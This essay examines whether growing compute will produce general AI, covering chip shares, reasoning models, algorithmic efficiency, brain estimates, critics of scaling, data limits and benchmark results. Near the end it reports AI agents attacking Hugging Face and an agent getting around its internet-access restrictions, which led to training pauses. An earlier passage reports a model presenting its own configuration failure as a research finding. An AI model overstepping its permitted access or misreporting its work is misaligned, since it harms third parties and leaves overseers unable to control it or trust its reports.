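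Developers have a strong incentive to sell more of their compute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute of all kinds, up from $0.40 in early 2025. But the podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that a developer that uses most of its chips for customers in effect admits that better models are not worth the investment. Today's models will look poor within a year, so the developer needs better ones to keep its customers.

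Internal use is also growing. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work. This figure is on the low side because Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish figures on how they allocate compute.

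### The leading developers' share of the world's compute

Even the largest developers use a limited part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025, including research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
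| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. Companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by then, but not all were running yet. If installation took three months, 16 million were in operation and the five developers had 38% of them. If it took six months, 12 million were in operation and they had 51%. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half, and that OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. Other users include smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models or the systems that choose what people see on social media.

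This leaves the leaders room to grow faster than the chip industry, but only for a few years. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the world's stock of chips.

### How GPT-5 improved with less training compute

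OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but its final training run probably used less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the specialised phases that follow pre-training.

Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found ways to train "reasoning" models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward chains that lead to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that this training method let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance.

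In one illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget, for about a ninth of the total cost. The tenfold saving on pre-training is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But this would have required more experiments and training tasks than it had, and Anthropic's models were already better at coding than OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI instead did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

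Although the final training run shrank, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI spent more on the search for better methods. Press reports projected that the company's spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its rivals.

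Prioritizing post-training saved compute only while that phase was small. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and could then grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. No public estimate is available yet to test this prediction.

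### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures on this kind of training. It made its reasoning model, R1, by training its V3 model further for about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of what V3 had taken. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition.

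Gains this large do not continue indefinitely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how results improve with compute. They found that the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. Some changes to the method raise the ceiling, while others only help the model reach it sooner. A curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the results at 100,000 GPU-hours well. Such predictions help a developer decide which methods are worth a large run, but these experiments were small compared with a frontier run.

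A developer can also improve a model's answers without further training by using more compute on each one. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74% of the AIME math problems with one attempt at each. When it made 64 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer, it solved 83%. With 1,000 attempts and a separate program to pick the best, it solved 93%. Each improvement required many times more compute, as with pre-training.

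In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared using compute for a larger model with using it for extra attempts and revisions by a smaller one. At the same total compute, the smaller model could outperform a model 14 times as large on questions it could sometimes answer. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions. Extra attempts help little if the model almost never finds a correct answer, or if nobody can tell which answer is correct.

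Longer reasoning shifts spending from training to inference. Training takes three times as much compute per token as generation, so inference has used as much as training when:

tokens generated = 3 × training tokens

Suppose a model has trained on 41 trillion tokens, as in the hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and gives a billion answers a day. If each answer has 500 tokens, inference will have used as much compute as training after about eight months. If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, this takes about three weeks. These estimates leave out the compute used to read users' prompts. Inference matches training in chip time even sooner, because chips have lower utilisation when they generate text.

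Reasoning also weakens the link between a model's training compute and what it can do. Two copies of the same model can give answers of very different quality if one uses a hundred times as much compute per question.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the compute, its efficiency is three times as high. Researchers combine this with hardware growth in a measure called effective compute:

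effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If efficiency triples every year, it grows ninefold from 2023 to 2025, so Grok 4's effective compute is 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2023 as the base year. A developer using 2023 methods would have needed that much physical compute for the same result.

Estimates of the annual gain vary widely. The usual figure of about threefold comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict standard texts equally well halved about every eight months. The study measured only text prediction, so it missed most of what post-training adds.

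*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Benchmark scores reflect post-training and better training data, which one would expect to raise the estimate.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimates that the compute later models need to match an earlier model's benchmark scores falls 16- to 60-fold a year. He attributes all the savings to algorithms, including any that come from training on a stronger model's outputs, so his estimate is a better guide to how fast followers can catch up than to how fast the leaders advance.

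| Annual gain | What it measures | Compute for the same result after two years | Effective compute of Grok 4, base year 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Prediction of text | 1/9 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 6× | Scores on many benchmarks | 1/36 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 16–60× | Later models catching up with earlier ones | 1/256 to 1/3,600 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ to 1.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

After two years, the highest estimate of effective compute is 400 times the lowest. When forecasters use effective compute to predict when general AI will arrive, their dates therefore depend heavily on the growth rate they choose.

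A single rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier study implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed the main improvements from small models one at a time and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, so the combined gain was under 100-fold.

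Much of the missing gain appeared only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew. By extrapolating this trend to the largest models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

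For example, suppose an old and a new training method perform equally well with one unit of compute, but loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05 with the old method and −0.06 with the new one. With a million units, the new method does as well as the old one would with 16 million. With a billion units, it does as well as the old one would with 63 billion. The new method therefore makes training 16 times as efficient for a developer with a million units and 63 times as efficient for one with a billion.

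If Gundlach and colleagues are right, universities and other small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than the usual threefold rate implies. Some of the measured progress also depended on growth in physical compute, because algorithms that help greatly at 10²⁵ FLOP were of little use when nobody could afford a training run that large. A slowdown in chip progress could therefore reduce the gains from algorithms too. But their explanation extrapolates from small experiments and covers a period with one unusually important design change.

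### Does compute also limit research?

Research into better algorithms needs chips for experiments. If a company can test only ten large models a month, hiring more researchers may mostly lengthen the queue of experiments. This limit matters most for the idea of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research and repeatedly speed up progress by making AI better at research, without any new chips.

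People who doubt that compute is a hard limit point out that researchers can choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models and extrapolate. If a model a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one large run. Others reply that somebody eventually has to check an idea at close to full scale. The work on transformers supports both sides. Their advantage was small in small models, but a series of small models was enough to show that it grew with size.

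Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace compute. They used an economic model that combines compute and labour into a single quantity of research effort. With equal weights, the formula is:

research effort = (½ × computeʳ + ½ × labourʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute if the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is above 1, but not if it is below 1. Suppose a company uses AI systems to multiply its research labour by 100 and keeps the compute for its experiments fixed. Research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, but less than doubles if σ is 0.5. As σ approaches zero, the extra labour becomes useless.

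Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2.58, a company should use six times as much compute per employee. If σ is zero, it should not change the ratio.

The basic version of the model measures research compute in FLOP and gives a σ of 2.58. The other version measures it in near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs close in size to the company's largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

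The two results differ because the price of a FLOP fell while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which looks like switching to the cheaper input if compute is priced by the FLOP. But their largest models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent more on experiments even as the price rose, so they apparently could not replace experiments with people.

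Neither version is clearly right. The basic one has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest training runs should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. The other version fits the intuition that larger models need larger tests, but its data are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run constant. A different constant ratio would leave σ unchanged, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make either estimate wrong.

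There are also only 27 observations, one per company per year. Headcounts include sales and other staff, and some wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

Whether labour can replace compute affects what a software-only explosion would require. If it can, progress can keep accelerating as long as AI systems add research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it cannot, each improvement would have to make the next proportional improvement easier to find. If that were true, even a fixed number of human researchers would produce explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

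Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, inference and final training runs as separate places where a compute shortage could slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves shortages of training and experimental compute out of its model, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion apply only if neither shortage limits progress.

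Compute seems to limit developers at least in the short run, if Epoch AI is right that OpenAI lacked the compute and time for the experiments it would have needed to make a larger model than GPT-5. AI systems that do research would also need chips to run. Anthropic's 30,000 agents draw on the same pool of compute as its experiments and customers, so adding agents leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

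## The argument that enough compute will produce general AI

People argued that growing compute would bring general AI long before today's language models. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

Without the date, the argument has three premises:

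1. Some finite amount of compute is enough to train a general AI, by a method that people will find.
2. The effective compute that a developer can use for one system will reach that amount.
3. Someone will spend it on training such a system.

If all three are true, general AI comes eventually. The conclusion doesn't say when.

The argument works only if all three premises refer to the same amount of compute. Evolution produced human brains by trial and error, so a finite search can lead to general intelligence, but repeating that search might take far more computing than anyone will ever have. Someone could reasonably accept the first premise because of evolution and the second because compute will probably grow another thousandfold, but the conclusion wouldn't follow, because those two amounts may differ.

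### Necessary, sufficient or scarcest

People who say that AI progress depends on compute can mean different things. Some mean only that general AI requires a certain minimum amount of compute, whatever the method. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it is of little use for prediction, because a developer could have enough chips and still lack the right method.

Others mean that compute is sufficient. They think today's methods would produce general AI without any major new idea if developers had enough chips and data. Most critics of scaling dispute this version of the argument.

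A third possibility is that compute is only the scarcest input. Ideas, data and skilled staff matter too, but chips are harder to get, so progress depends on the supply of chips. Which input is scarcest can change. OpenAI seems to have been short of training tasks as well as compute for experiments when it built GPT-5.

The three-premise argument allows for new methods, so it can hold even if compute alone isn't enough to produce general AI. But it assumes that people will find those methods. This assumption is more plausible if compute is the scarcest input, because cheaper computing lets researchers try more ideas.

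### What a mind costs to run

The human brain is the main reason to think that general AI needs a finite and perhaps not very large amount of compute. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movements at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

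The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting, for example. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate:

| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons, and the cost of modelling each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
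| Functional, retina | Neural networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | Image-recognition networks, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The least energy needed to erase information, and the brain's 20 watts | About 7 × 10²¹ at most |
| Communication | Traffic within the brain compared with traffic in computers | 10¹⁴ or less, up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

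Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks a neuron fires once every one to ten seconds. Therefore, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Simple models use about 1 FLOP to calculate a signal's effect on the next neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. He expects the same range to cover learning, but is less sure of this.

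The visual-cortex estimate involves more guesswork. Recognising ten images a second takes a standard network about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and the brain devotes between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity to the task. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls his figures for the last two steps "very made-up".

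The energy limit isn't a strict upper bound either, because the brain may not do anything resembling a computer's arithmetic. Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

One H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but far less memory than Moravec's estimate for the human brain. He assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, which comes to 100 TB, or the memory of 1,250 H100s.

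These estimates assume that a powerful enough computer could in principle do any cognitive task the brain can. Carlsmith states this assumption at the start of his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Someone who thinks minds depend on something no computer can reproduce will not accept the brain as evidence.

### What a mind costs to find

The brain is evidence of how much compute it takes to run a mind once someone has the right program. Finding that program is a separate problem, and Carlsmith warns that his estimates don't mean general AI is close. To train a system, a developer has to run it a great many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go against itself.

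If training a general AI took only as much computing as a person's brain does in the first 30 years of life, it would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over roughly 10⁹ seconds. DeepSeek's V3 used three times that much in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 500 times that much. Even if the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total would be only a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

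Therefore, either current methods learn much less efficiently than people do, or people start with a great advantage from evolution. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, according to Moravec, while the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6.5 trillion. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, but it could still encode an exceptionally good way of learning. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to discover one as good.

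Moravec expected that in the 2020s, machines costing around $1,000 would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second, his estimate for the human brain. An H100 that sold for $30,000 does ten times that many operations per second, or about $3,000 for the equivalent of one brain, so he was roughly right about the hardware. But he also thought that AI progress kept pace with researchers' access to faster machines, and human-like robots did not arrive when the chips did. This is evidence against any argument that general AI follows automatically from brain-sized hardware.

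### The Bitter Lesson

AI's history gives another reason to expect that people will find a method. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge.

In chess, most researchers tried to program in human understanding of the game, but a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened twenty years later in Go, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision also moved from hand-designed features to learned ones.

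Sutton argues that computing gets much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. During the project, adding human knowledge is the best way to improve a program, but over a longer period that knowledge makes the program more complicated and less able to benefit from faster machines. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving with more compute.

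Sutton's examples are good evidence about which methods to pursue, but weaker evidence that those methods will lead to general AI. The examples are all problems that researchers have largely solved, most with a clear measure of success, so they leave out problems on which more computing achieved little. Each success also depended on someone finding a way to use the compute. Search, for example, succeeded at Go only two decades after it had succeeded at chess.

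It is also unclear whether language models follow Sutton's advice. He wrote that AI systems should be able to discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have already discovered. Language models use enormous amounts of compute, but they begin by imitating human writing. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models were the wrong route to general intelligence because they don't learn from their own experience.

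### Falling loss and general ability

The case for scaling language models rests mostly on scaling laws, which predict that loss will keep falling as models are scaled up. Models with lower loss have generally been more capable, so further drops in loss should make models more capable still.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has explained why predicting text might require real understanding. His example is a detective novel in which the detective names the criminal on the last page. To predict the name, a model has to follow the plot and weigh the clues.

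But the loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them are like the detective's last word. A model can predict nearly every token of a long calculation correctly and still get the answer wrong because of one slip, which hardly changes the average. Some of the loss can never disappear, because nobody could predict exactly what a person will write.

Lowering the loss also takes steep increases in compute. With the exponent of about −0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the graphs used to celebrate scaling also show how inefficient it is. This inefficiency doesn't rule out general AI, because a small drop in loss may bring a large gain in ability.

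Recent progress has depended heavily on new methods. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. Reasoning takes a lot of compute, so this fits the argument that people will find ways to use more of it, but it fits less well with the idea that developers only need to make the same kind of model bigger.

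### Critics of scaling

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. He argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that an intelligent machine needs an internal model of the world, which it can use to plan and to predict the results of its actions. He considers text a poor source for such a model. By his estimate, a four-year-old's eyes have taken in at least as much data as the text used to train the largest language models.

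LeCun wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data, which would also take a lot of compute. He could therefore accept all three premises and still believe that companies are spending their money on the wrong method.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable when a situation differs from their training examples. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he recommended combining them with explicit symbols and rules. Developers have since had great success with models that write and run computer programs, which is a way of using symbols. Marcus can claim this as support, but people who favour scaling can reply that the models learned to do it in training, without anyone building in a separate system of rules.

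Sutskever's doubts are harder to dismiss because he did much to establish scaling. In November 2025 Sutskever, who now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His main concern was that they generalise much worse than people. A model might do well on difficult tests, yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one in a program, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

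Sutskever rejected the claim that current methods are sufficient, but he still expected people to find better ones and build AI that could learn as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. The evidence so far supports his concern about learning. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that models struggle to learn from their own attempts.

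Ord also objects that reinforcement learning gives a model much less information than pre-training does for the same amount of compute. In pre-training, a model receives a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single mark for success or failure. One reply is that a mark for completing a long task may be worth more than thousands of small corrections to the wording of a text. If Ord is right, though, general AI would require more compute than the recent gains suggest. That would delay general AI, but would prevent it only if that much compute turned out to be unattainable.

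### Running out of text

Developers could also run out of good training data. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. Under the Chinchilla rule, one pass through that text would be enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, and would take 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach that amount in the summer of 2028.

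Mixture-of-experts models would use up the text sooner. At Nesov's ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same trend would reach a run of that size in early 2027. Much of the text on the web is also too poor to be worth using.

Developers can get more training from the same text by repeating it. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text. Four passes would give 2,000 trillion tokens, enough under the Chinchilla rule for a run with 16 times as much compute as a single pass, or 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Their experiments used models of up to 9 billion parameters, so nobody can be sure that repetition works at that scale.

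Models can also produce their own training data. This works best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the results and the supply of new problems is practically unlimited. It is much harder for tasks that require judgement, because someone has to decide whether each result is good.

The shortage of text isn't a fundamental barrier, because children learn language from far less. A child encounters up to about 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training models on small amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 100,000 times as many tokens. There would be more than enough text for a training method as efficient as a child's learning, but no one has found one yet.

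### Unfamiliar games

Falling loss is only indirect evidence of general ability, so tests on unfamiliar tasks are more informative. ARC-AGI-3, one of the most relevant, consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

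The scoring penalises wasted moves. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the ratio of human moves to AI moves, squared and capped at 100%. If a person needs 10 moves and a model needs 100, the model gets 1%. The human move count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players.

Models were hopeless at these games in March 2026 and good at them by September:

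| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize first published a launch score of 0.37% and later revised the best result to 0.5%. A model that completed every level with about 26% more moves than the human player would score 63%, so if Astra solved most levels, its result in the standard setup is close to human performance.

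According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. This is evidence against the view that language models cannot build models of an unfamiliar world, although these worlds are small and abstract.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup also preserves its reasoning between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI itself ran GPT-5.6 Sol with preserved reasoning. Some of the early failures therefore came from how the models kept track of their work, not from a lack of training compute.

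More compute can't explain much of the rise from March to September, because at fivefold annual growth, training compute only slightly more than doubles in six months. Developers must have improved their methods, and they may also have trained for this kind of test, since its format was public by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. It did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This fits Chollet's objection that enough training can produce skill at a task without general ability.

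### Real work

Models perform less impressively on tests of ordinary work. Epoch AI's staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and an employee would have had to revise or redo their work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

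The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on anything that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard for employees either, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index. Zvi complains of the same gap in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants.

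Long projects are even harder for AI models. On a benchmark that gives models weeks' worth of scattered emails, messages and meeting transcripts, the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

A model can fail most tasks even when it meets most of the requirements in each one. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each with the same independent probability. If that probability is 84%, the model completes 3% of tasks. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Modest gains in reliability on each requirement can therefore turn near-total failure into frequent success. Epoch AI has already seen this happen with basic chart-making, which its staff dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. They now partly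 automate that work.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement is broad. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations in which workers judged how well AI did tasks from their own occupations. They found steady gains across a wide range of work and little sign of sudden jumps on a few tasks. But their study covered only tasks that involve text, and even a high score on these would not prove that AI could do a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) make this point about three well-known tests of professional work, whose tasks are more self-contained than real jobs.

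Whether general AI already exists depends partly on the definition. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's charter, general AI must outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Epoch AI's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that current models do. But Epoch AI tested only the work of one research institute. Current models would also probably meet some less demanding definitions.

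### Can usable compute reach the amount?

Even if some amount of compute is enough for general AI, it might be more than any developer can use. Epoch AI estimated that latency limits a single training run to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, or 6,000 to 200,000 times its estimate for Grok 4. If better algorithms kept tripling efficiency every year for ten years, effective compute could be nearly 60,000 times higher still, although some of those gains may depend on growth in physical compute.

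Physical limits would allow computers to become much more energy-efficient. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain matches the speed of an H100 chip on 20 watts, while Colossus 2 uses about 650 watts for the same speed. The minimum energy for erasing information would allow about 200 million times as many operations per watt as Colossus 2 achieves, or closer to 300,000 times as many if circuits erased as much information as today's do. Nobody knows how to build computers that approach either limit.

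Under this argument, a slowdown in chip production or a shortage of power would only delay general AI. The premise that compute will reach the necessary amount would be false only if growth stopped permanently before then. That is unlikely if the necessary amount is 10²⁸ FLOP, which frontier training runs would pass in 2027 on the current trend, but quite possible if general AI requires as much compute as repeating evolution.

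### Will anyone spend it?

Moravec did not expect anyone in his time to tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one "ersatz-human" when millions of real people were available for less. But he also observed that a robot's training can be copied to other machines. This changed the economics, because a company pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for.

The commercial returns are already large enough to keep companies spending. Anthropic earned about twice what it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Competition adds to the pressure to spend. OpenAI claims that its newest model beats Anthropic's on a test of professional work at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Developers could sell cheaper, specialised models instead, but so far they have sold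 mainly general ones.

Several events in 2026 are evidence against this argument. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

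OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training of its most capable models, and would also pause testing them and running them with tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed.

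These pauses show that developers will sometimes put expensive plans on hold for safety. But each followed a specific incident, and the August ones lasted only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after announcing its September pause, though it may have done much of the training before the pause. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company also acknowledged this was the first model it had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

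None of these decisions put a lasting limit on compute. The US government has shown little interest in imposing one, and the agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. Amodei's proposal could lead to something stronger, but a coordinated slowdown would only delay general AI unless it became permanent.

This premise is also hard to refute because it refers only to "someone", so it fails only if every capable developer holds back. That may be feasible at first, because only a few companies and governments could afford the $74 billion training run that the recent trend implies for mid-2029. But if chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent rates, the same result will cost around $40 million five years later, and any agreement to hold back would have to cover far more organisations.

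### What would count against "eventually"

The argument sets no date, so a failure to produce general AI by 2030 or 2040 would not refute it, though it should reduce people's confidence. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that no reachable amount of compute is enough, and spreads the other 90% evenly over the possibility that the amount needed lies in each of the twelve orders of magnitude from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP. If developers passed 10³⁰ FLOP without success, the chance that no reachable amount is enough would rise to 18%. If they passed 10³⁵, it would rise to 57%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much compute developers might have to use without success before someone who began fairly confident became sceptical.

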